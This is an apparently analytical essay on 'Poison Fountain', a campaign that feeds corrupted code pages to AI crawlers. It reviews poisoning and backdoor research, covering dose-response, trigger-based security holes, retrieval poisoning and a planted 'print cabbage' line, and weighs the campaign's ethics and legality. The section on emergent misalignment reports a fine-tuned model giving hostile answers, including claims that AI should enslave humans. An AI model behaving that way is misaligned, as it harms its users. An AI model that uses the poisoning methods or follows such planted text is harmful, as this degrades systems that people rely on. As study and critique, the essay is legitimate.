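Noise sometimes makes training unstable, and the loss rises sharply instead of falling. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), researchers added random tokens to part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4 and measured how often this happened. When they used only five different noise tokens, the choice of tokens made little difference. A developer would notice this failure during training and could go back to an earlier version of the model.

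The most relevant question for an untargeted campaign is how the damage grows with the dose. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of their pretraining data was poisoned. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results approximately followed

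Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

*C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. The exponent *a* largely determines whether a tiny dose matters. Suppose 10% poison raises perplexity by 5%, and we want to know the effect of 0.001%, a dose 10,000 times smaller.

| Exponent *a* | Increase in perplexity at a dose of 0.001% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000005% |
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% |

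Simple theories of training predict an exponent of 2. Training on clean data takes a model close to the bottom of a valley whose height represents the model's loss. A little poison shifts the model sideways by a distance proportional to the dose. The valley is nearly flat at the bottom, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss changes smoothly with the dose. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the simple theory must be incomplete.

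They suggest that rare examples are responsible. Some of the most useful information in a dataset comes from unusual examples, which can look much like poison. A learner that limits the influence of unusual examples lets in less poison but loses some of this information. The researchers worked out the best compromise in a simplified mathematical model. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2), where a higher *q* means that extreme examples are rarer. If data is plentiful compared with the number of parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 3, these formulas give 0.6 and about 1.33.

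An exponent below 1 would help the campaign, because cutting the dose to a tenth would cut the damage by less than a factor of ten. But the damage would still shrink towards zero, with no threshold at which a few hundred documents suddenly take effect. Larger models had a higher *C* and a higher *a*. A very large dose therefore damages them more, but the damage falls faster as the dose shrinks. Halder and colleagues used higher doses than backdoor studies do, so it is uncertain whether the formula holds for doses of a few parts per million.

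Poisoning 1% of the training data for a model like Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, would take 59 billion tokens. If a typical document is 10 kilobytes, or 2,500 tokens, that is about 24 million documents. The service could generate that many in six hours at its target rate, so the main obstacle is getting that many through the filters and into a dataset.

### Bugs in training code

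AI companies already train models on a lot of faulty code because programmers often publish bugs. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), researchers found quality problems in about 5% of the functions in public code datasets. They fine-tuned two copies of a model (trained them further on a smaller dataset), one with all the functions and the other with only the clean ones. Both copies wrote code about equally well.

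Other experiments suggest that bugs have more influence than their numbers would imply. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) checked whether a model's training data contained the buggy version of a piece of code, the corrected version or both, then had the model complete the code. Although the training data contained more fixes than bugs overall, the models wrote the buggy version more often in every group, and most of all when they had seen only the bug. Some measures of probability still favored the corrected code, so a model may write a bug even when it assigns a high probability to the corrected code.

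Similarly, in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completing code known to be prone to bugs were about as likely to write a bug as a correct answer. They got 12.27% of these tasks right, a far lower share than with ordinary code. This may be partly because such code is difficult, which is why human programmers got it wrong too.

These findings weaken the argument that errors do no harm when correct examples outnumber them. But Poison Fountain's errors rarely repeat, while a model may train on the same real bug many times because programmers tend to make the same mistakes and copy each other's code.

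*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and identified 12 recurring links between problems in training data and problems in generated code. It also called for more controlled experiments to establish which data faults cause which code faults.

One such experiment is close to the campaign's aim. FunPoison is a tool for programmers who want to stop others from training models on their code without permission. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Train in Vain* to add short, useless fragments to some of 100,000 Java functions. They then fine-tuned the code model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on the altered dataset and tested the model on programming tasks.

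| Data used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| Functions with fragments added to 10% | 20% |
| The same, but with the fragments in parts of the program that never run | 38% |

Altering a tenth of the functions left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Altering the same share lowered the score of a larger model, CodeLlama-7B, from 31% to 23%, and that of DeepSeek-Coder from 41% to 16% on another set of tasks.

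The altered code still works. When the researchers added fragments to a tenth of the functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, the library passed all 57,764 of its tests. The damage came from the model learning to put similar fragments into its own programs. Of the 435 answers with one telltale pattern, 415 failed.

Xiao and colleagues compared FunPoison with CoProtector, an older tool that resembles Poison Fountain more closely than FunPoison does because it makes code or its comments wrong. Three of CoProtector's methods (corrupting the code, splicing in pieces of other programs and scrambling the names) had a noticeable effect only when the researchers applied them to every function. A fourth method, reversing the meaning of comments, had no significant effect even then.

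Broken code therefore did far less harm than working code with a recurring quirk, which fits Krestnikov's finding that predictable errors are the most damaging. The comparison is imperfect, because CoProtector's changes are cruder than Poison Fountain's and most of the resulting code doesn't compile. In addition, FunPoison's 10% figure is for fine-tuning, and the researchers left open how the method affects pretraining and reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results).

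Targeted poisoning of code is also possible, but it took far more than 250 examples in a recent experiment. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues trained models to write code with a particular security hole whenever the user's own code followed a certain formatting style. When that style was present, one model with 32 billion parameters produced the security hole in up to 95% of cases. Its scores on standard programming tests fell by less than 6%, so a user would have little reason to suspect a problem.

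The researchers used between about 13,600 and 32,700 training examples for each type of security hole, some of them harmless. They assumed that the attacker fine-tunes the model before publishing it, and so has complete control over the fine-tuning. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning on insecure code from real open-source projects didn't work well because the code was of poor quality and did too many different things, so the researchers generated more uniform examples. Poison Fountain has no control over training, and its examples vary widely.

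### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Training a model on bad code can also change how it behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure programs and did not warn the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

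The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The programs were the same, so the code alone could not have caused the change in behaviour. A likely explanation is that the model learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users.

All the examples in this experiment contained insecure code, and the researchers trained a finished model on them as its own answers. Poison Fountain's documents would instead reach a model during pretraining, as ordinary web pages among trillions of tokens of other text. Most of their errors are also ordinary mistakes, which may suggest carelessness rather than malice.

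*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour even in models trained on concentrated bad data. Developers use far more examples than that in post-training. Poison Fountain is therefore unlikely to cause this kind of misbehaviour at any concentration it can realistically achieve, though nobody has tested this.

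### Would post-training repair the damage?

Whether poison survives post-training may depend on whether it is targeted. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters that had been poisoned during pretraining. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger survived both training on examples of good answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is unsurprising, because normal post-training examples don't contain the trigger and so don't train the model to respond to it differently.

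Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from text favoring one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The reasons in the poisoned text varied, including safety and price, but they always favored the same company. The trained models favored that company in sentences that were not in their training data.

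The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. If this trend continues, such fine-tuning would remove more of the bias from a commercial-size model. But Graf and colleagues did not test larger models, and a preference between two companies is different from the ability to write correct programs.

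For code, developers can fix the problem more directly by rewarding a model in post-training only when its programs pass automatic tests. Suppose poisoned data has raised the share of programs in which a model swaps two instructions from 1% to 2%. If the model writes 100,000 programs during post-training and the tests catch every swap, about 2,000 programs will fail because of a swap. Each failure makes the model slightly less likely to repeat the mistake. The developer doesn't have to know that anyone poisoned the data or that the error rate has gone up.

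Such training should therefore correct most of the general programming errors that Poison Fountain could cause. I would be less confident about three kinds of damage

 that such tests can miss. A test suite catches only what it checks, so the Swift program that never saves its list would pass unless a test saved a list and read it back. False facts in documentation, such as a nonexistent version of Python, usually have no test at all. And a model may practise too little with an obscure library to unlearn errors about it.

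No published experiment appears to have measured how well post-training counteracts poisoned pretraining data. At modest cost, researchers could train several copies of a small model with different shares of Poison Fountain's output, train others on the undamaged originals of the same documents, and compare them before and after post-training. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, poisoning 1% of the data would take about 80,000 documents.

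### Poison that a model reads while it answers

Bad code can also reach users without a model being trained on it. Like chatbots that search the web, many programming assistants look up code and documentation when they receive a request. One flawed document can then be enough to produce bad code, because the model reads it just before answering.

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, wrote 85 pieces of insecure code, each for one programming task they expected a user to request. They added false comments describing the code as safe, then added the code to a collection of 12,053 harmless entries. For every task, the matching piece appeared among the top three search results. Three models then reproduced that piece's security hole in 80 to 93% of cases. A defence that adds security advice to the model's input reduced this to between 40 and 71%.

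Poison Fountain would probably be much less effective, because its documents are not written for particular requests. An assistant that opened a page on a participating website might receive poison if the site identified it as a crawler, but the document would usually be unrelated to the user's request. The risk is greater if a search engine has stored one of the documents. A programmer who asks about time zones in Python could then get advice based on the page about "Python 3.20+".

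## The arguments for and against, and the law

Poison Fountain could harm programmers who follow bad advice about "Python 3.20+" but have probably never sent a crawler to anyone's website. Its supporters have different goals, and whether they can justify this risk depends on which goal they are pursuing.

### Three reasons to poison

The founders want to slow AI, which they believe endangers humanity. Many website owners want to retaliate against crawlers that ignore robots.txt and raise hosting costs. Writers, artists and programmers want to stop companies from taking their work without consent. Supporters often give all three reasons at once, but each goal requires a different campaign.

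| Reason | Target | When to stop | If a company filters out the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Anyone building highly capable models | When development stops | A failure, unless filtering is expensive |
| Crawler costs | Crawlers that ignore robots.txt or overload sites | When they behave | Irrelevant, unless the crawler also stays away |
| Work taken without consent | Companies that train on such work | When they ask permission | A success, because the company doesn't get the work |

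The founders would still target a company that crawled politely and paid for every page, because its models would be just as capable. The other two groups would have no reason to poison its training data.

Bailey argues in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* that if enough people made models less accurate, companies might start asking for consent before they collect anything. Bailey doubts that this would be enough, since forcing companies to behave ethically would take worldwide legislation. Bailey suggests a mild poison, a line at the end of each blog post telling a model to print the word "cabbage" over and over, and wants to keep the posts usable for people with screen readers.

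Some academics defend poisoning on similar grounds. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, sees it as a response to companies' intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) treats it as a rough response to exploitation, privacy violations and unequal ownership of data, but rejects vigilantism. These arguments concern wrongs done with particular data, so they don't justify damaging a model whose developer had permission to use all its training data.

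The plugin for Discourse forums, whose developer is not affiliated with the campaign, comes close to a consent-based version of Poison Fountain. According to its page, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, it adds the poisoned pages to the site's robots.txt exclusions by default, so crawlers that obey the file never fetch them. The campaign's own service does not exempt those crawlers.

*Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can use data to pressure technology companies, explains why filtering matters differently to the three groups. If a company detects and deletes poisoned data, the poisoning becomes a "data strike", in which people withhold their data. A participating website sends crawlers poison in place of its real pages, so a novelist whose site is blocklisted has still kept the novel away from that crawler, which is what the novelist wanted.

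### What crawlers cost

Good evidence supports the complaint about hosting costs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs that collect images for AI models, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. *Robots all the way down*, by jsr6720, quotes the foundation as saying that bots caused at least 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. A bot's page view therefore generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Those percentages cover all bots, not only those working for AI companies.

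Bots cost more to serve than people because of the pages they request. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* explains that the foundation keeps copies of pages in caching centres around the world. Most people want popular pages, which a nearby centre can supply cheaply. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which more often have to come from one of the two main data centres.

Smaller organisations have similar trouble. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that bots were disrupting many online museum and library collections. Most of the institutions noticed the bots only once their sites had problems. Search Engine Journal describes crawlers that trigger shopping-cart pages, which a shop's server usually has to rebuild for each request. It also cites a report that attributes roughly 80% of AI crawling to model training.

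Poisoning is a poor way to reduce these costs, however. A participating website has to fetch each document from the campaign's service and then send it to the crawler, so a 10-kilobyte document creates 20 kilobytes of traffic. That is much less than a two-megabyte photograph, but refusing the request would use even less. The developer of the tarpit Iocaine told Ars Technica that serving its output to crawlers costs about as much as serving his website.

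Poison might reduce crawling indirectly. A reader in atomic128's Hacker News thread welcomed anything that pushed companies towards smarter scrapers, because current ones keep downloading pages that haven't changed. Another reader replied that companies would get better at sorting downloaded pages, not at downloading fewer. The reply is convincing for ordinary filters, which discard a page after the website has paid to send it. A website benefits only if the company tells its crawler to stay away.

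A more direct option for website owners is to use a service that blocks crawlers before they reach the site. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested such services in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) and found that they protect better than robots.txt but have limits of their own. Owners would still have to choose carefully which bots to block or poison, because search engines, the Internet Archive and scientists also depend on scraping, as the digital rights group EFF points out.

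### Is it civil disobedience?

In April 2026, three researchers at Monash University in Australia, who work in sociology, data science and criminology, asked in The Conversation whether data poisoning could be civil disobedience. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) is a reprint. They compare it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to workers who broke farm machinery or put salt in sugar bowls. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

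1. Breaking the law can be justifiable when legal practices cause serious injustice.
2. AI companies may be violating people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work and education with the state's approval.
3. If so, poisoning their models to prevent such harms may be justified even where it is illegal.

They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience as a stabilising device in a constitutional system. Rawls used the term fairly narrowly, for a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law by people who aim to change laws or policies and accept the legal consequences. He also thought they should normally have tried legal means first.

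Poison Fountain is only partly open. The founders publish their purpose and the service, but not their names. People who run participating websites also hide the poison from human visitors and hope the crawler's owner won't recognise it. Poison works best when nobody notices it, unlike Parks's protest, which worked because everyone could see what she was doing.

The founders have not offered to accept any legal consequences, and nobody could hold them to such an offer while they remain anonymous. It is also unclear whether they or their supporters are breaking the law. If they aren't, their campaign may be legal protest or legal sabotage, but it doesn't fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience.

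Whether the harm is proportionate depends on the reason for causing it. Website owners can block crawlers without making anybody's software worse, so hosting bills are a weak justification for damaging a model that millions of people use. Creators can sometimes get compensation by suing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But many people whose work is online could never afford a lawsuit.

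The founders can argue that reducing the risk of human extinction justifies some faulty software. To support this, they have to show that the risk is high and that poisoning reduces it by enough to outweigh the harm, but nobody knows whether poisoning reduces the risk at all. Without the second requirement, a large enough threat would justify almost any action, however unlikely it was to help.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this matters. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* that secret or anonymous lawbreaking, such as helping people escape slavery, can also be justified. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't settle whether the campaign is justified, but it means supporters have to defend it as sabotage and can't rely on the special respect many people have for open protest.

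*Technologies of Resistance to AI* (2023), by Agnew, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides a theory that suits the campaign better. It argues that the people whom AI affects should be able to change or even destroy datasets and models without the owners' permission. The paper assesses tools by whose consent they require, how accessible they are, how quickly they work, and what risks they create. Poison Fountain needs no consent from AI companies, but most people don't run a website, and months can pass before a crawled page affects a finished model.

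Their theory also focuses on marginalised people resisting harm to themselves. They note that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed looms in the 1800s, objected only to machines that lowered wages by making worse cloth. The founders' objection to machine intelligence is much broader. Someone who relies on a model to read letters aloud or write software has no say in whether the campaign makes that model worse.

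### Would it hurt the wrong people?

The Monash researchers themselves see a significant problem with poisoning, which is that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could add to the harms that the poisoners want to prevent. TechRadar worries most about specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, because their developers often use narrower datasets and fewer security checks. This is plausible, but such a system would be exposed only if its developer trained it on crawled pages or started from an affected model.

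Readers in atomic128's thread had two replies. One was that several people have to make bad decisions before a faulty model can kill a patient, so the poisoner isn't solely to blame. That is true, but the poisoner would still be partly to blame. The other was that people should stop trusting language models, and that the loss of trust "cannot come soon enough".

The second reply works only if people notice the errors. Suppose poison causes a model to make a mistake in one extra program out of 10,000. If users accept a million of its programs a day, they would get 100 more faulty ones, but the model's score on a programming test would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Obvious errors would reduce trust more, but a developer would also be more likely to find and fix them.

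Poisoned code that gets into a model can hurt users before it hurts the company. If companies filter the code out before training, it doesn't harm users, but it slows AI only by adding the cost of filtering. Supporters can avoid much of this problem by aiming only to raise companies' costs, but the founders say they want to damage the models themselves.

Researchers who study poisoning have taken more care to protect third parties. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a study of AI systems that do scientific research, kept its poisoned datasets behind a password and off the public internet, even though this made the experiment less realistic. Zhang and colleagues printed a few examples of the poison they collected but did not release the full collection. Poison Fountain asks people to put poisoned data on the public internet, where it can end up in archives such as Common Crawl that also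 serve researchers who have nothing to do with building AI.

### Who would benefit?

Large AI companies could gain from more poisoned data on the web. A detector for poisoned data that costs $2 million to develop would take 20% of a small company's $10 million budget but only 0.02% of a large company's $10 billion budget. Large companies can also buy clean data from publishers and train on their users' conversations.

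Small developers can still use the Common Crawl releases from before the campaign and datasets such as FineWeb, all of which are free. They can also use any good filter or blocklist that another group publishes. They would be at a disadvantage mainly with new material, which they would have to clean themselves or wait for someone else to clean.

Website owners who depend on search traffic have a strong reason to spare Google even if they poison its competitors. One reader in atomic128's thread argued that people may poison newer companies, but nobody with commercial content will completely shut out Google. Owners can refuse some AI uses through a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended, but Google has no separate crawler for it, so a site would have to send poison to Google's ordinary crawler and risk its place in the search results. Google's spam rules also forbid "cloaking", which means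 showing a search engine different content from what people see.

Another objection is that the campaign might improve the AI systems its founders want to harm. AI companies can train detectors on its output and use the damaged programs to teach a model to find bugs, especially if they can match each program with its undamaged original.

In speckx's thread, commenters disagreed about whether a company can always train a detector on public poison. One objected that nobody can train a model to match text to its cryptographic fingerprint. Another answered that poison only works if it differs from good data in some way that a model can learn. Recognising Poison Fountain's errors is certainly easier than matching text to a cryptographic fingerprint.

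A better defence of the campaign is that detectors need maintenance. A third commenter compared poisoning to email spam, which companies filter well only as long as they are willing to pay for it. Each new version of the campaign's generator could make existing detectors less accurate. That would help someone who wants to raise companies' costs, but not someone who wants crawlers to go away.

### Is it illegal to give a crawler false pages?

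No prosecution, lawsuit or official statement about Poison Fountain appears to be public. Lawyers have paid more attention to the people who run crawlers. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) warns companies that they may be liable if they scrape data impermissibly. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses the main US computer-crime law in relation to AI companies whose models had broken into other companies' systems. Sullivan's *Fighting Fire with Venom* presents a toolkit that sends misleading pages to crawlers, and acknowledges that the toolkit raises legal and ethical dilemmas.

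Publishing something false on one's own website is usually legal. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The legal risk comes from deliberately using false material to damage someone else's computer system or data. All four jurisdictions below have laws against such damage, but their wording differs.

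| Jurisdiction | Closest computer-crime law | What could help a prosecutor | What could help a website owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Sending "information" can be enough, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data | The sender must intentionally cause damage without authorisation |
| United Kingdom | Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Covers acts meant to impair the reliability of data, and recklessness can be enough | The act must be unauthorised, and the person must know that it is |
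| European Union | Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems | Countries can go further; France punishes fraudulently introducing data into a system | The directive's data offence covers damaging or altering data but doesn't mention adding any |
| Australia | Criminal Code, section 477.2 | Adding data counts as modifying it, and recklessness about the harm is enough | A hidden purpose alone does not make an act unauthorised |

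How these laws apply to a poisoned web page is conjecture, and much depends on whether the crawler's owner has consented to receiving it. The crawler requested the page, which could imply consent. But in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), an English court considered a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer. It held that a company with an email address consents to receiving ordinary emails, but not emails sent to disrupt its system. A British prosecutor could similarly argue that AI companies consent to receiving web pages, including mistaken ones, but not pages designed to damage a model. The Australian rule about hidden purposes would make that argument harder in Australia.

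It is also unclear whether false data damages a computer. In an online discussion of feeding false data to a company's analytics software, a commenter called mindslight argued that a computer is not damaged when it stores what somebody sends it. Another commenter quoted the US definition of damage, "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", and thought it plainly applied. Both readings are reasonable. The crawler stores a faithful copy of the page and its other files remain intact, but the dataset as a whole becomes less reliable. The British wording, which mentions reliability, fits poisoning better than the American wording does.

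In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described the damage covered by the US law as technological harm, such as the corruption of files. That description may favour the narrower reading, although the case was about a police officer's misuse of a database. A US prosecutor would also have to prove that the poison caused damage, or charge an attempt. No one has shown that Poison Fountain has affected any model.

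The founders are probably in a weaker legal position than the website owners. A prosecutor could quote the founders' statement of purpose as evidence of intent, while an owner who tells crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages can say they meant to protect the site. But a warning isn't a complete defence. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa court made a couple pay a trespasser injured by a shotgun trap they had set in an empty farmhouse. Bad code is far less serious than a shotgun, but the case shows that a wrongdoer can have rights against someone who sets a trap.

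### Contracts and faulty products

The Monash researchers think interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. That could matter to a website owner who has an account with the company. An owner who has never agreed to the terms generally can't breach them, and a crawler's visit doesn't create an agreement.

Website owners have a similar problem enforcing their terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free* explains that US courts are very sceptical of terms that visitors supposedly accept just by using a site. Reddit has argued that a sophisticated AI company that actually knows about the terms can't plead ignorance. If courts accept this, owners will have a stronger legal alternative to poisoning.

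The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect data poisoning. The Act does not make poisoning a crime, but it weakens a company's excuse that it could not have expected anyone to poison its data.

Someone harmed by a poisoned model would usually find it easier to sue the AI company than the poisoner. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They also don't let a manufacturer reduce its liability to the victim on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and caused the damage. Suing the poisoner would mean tracing the model's error back to a particular website, which may be impossible.

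A web page itself is unlikely to count as a defective product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. A US appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1991 about an encyclopedia of mushrooms, after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. The US and EU rules therefore give victims little help against someone who publishes bad documentation. Australian consumer law forbids misleading conduct in trade or commerce, which could cover a business that serves false manuals but probably not a hobbyist.

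### Publishing a stranger's pages

People who relay whatever the campaign sends could easily end up hosting material that others don't want to host themselves, as a reader in atomic128's thread warned. The Discourse plugin's page also tells users that they are trusting and forwarding someone else's content. By default, the plugin accepts only text and serves it as plain text, which keeps out illegal images and programs that could run in a visitor's browser, but not defamatory text.

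US law gives website owners considerable protection against claims such as defamation. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026), users and providers of online services are not treated as the publishers of information from "another information content provider". A court could decide that a website owner who merely relays the feed qualifies for this protection, which does not cover federal crimes or copyright infringement. EU law protects services that store material at a user's request, but an owner who fetches the material from another server doesn't fit that description.

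Copyright may be the most realistic risk. The service seems to work by damaging genuine documents, so some of its output could be altered copies of other people's articles and programs. Many open-source licences let people publish modified code only if they keep the author's notice. A programmer who joined the campaign to protect their own work could therefore infringe someone else's copyright. Nobody appears to have traced enough of the originals to know how often this happens.

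If the founders do work for AI companies, secretly sabotaging their employers' products would also clearly breach the duty of loyalty that employees generally owe. The companies could dismiss them and perhaps sue, without having to prove that publishing a poisoned web page is a computer crime.
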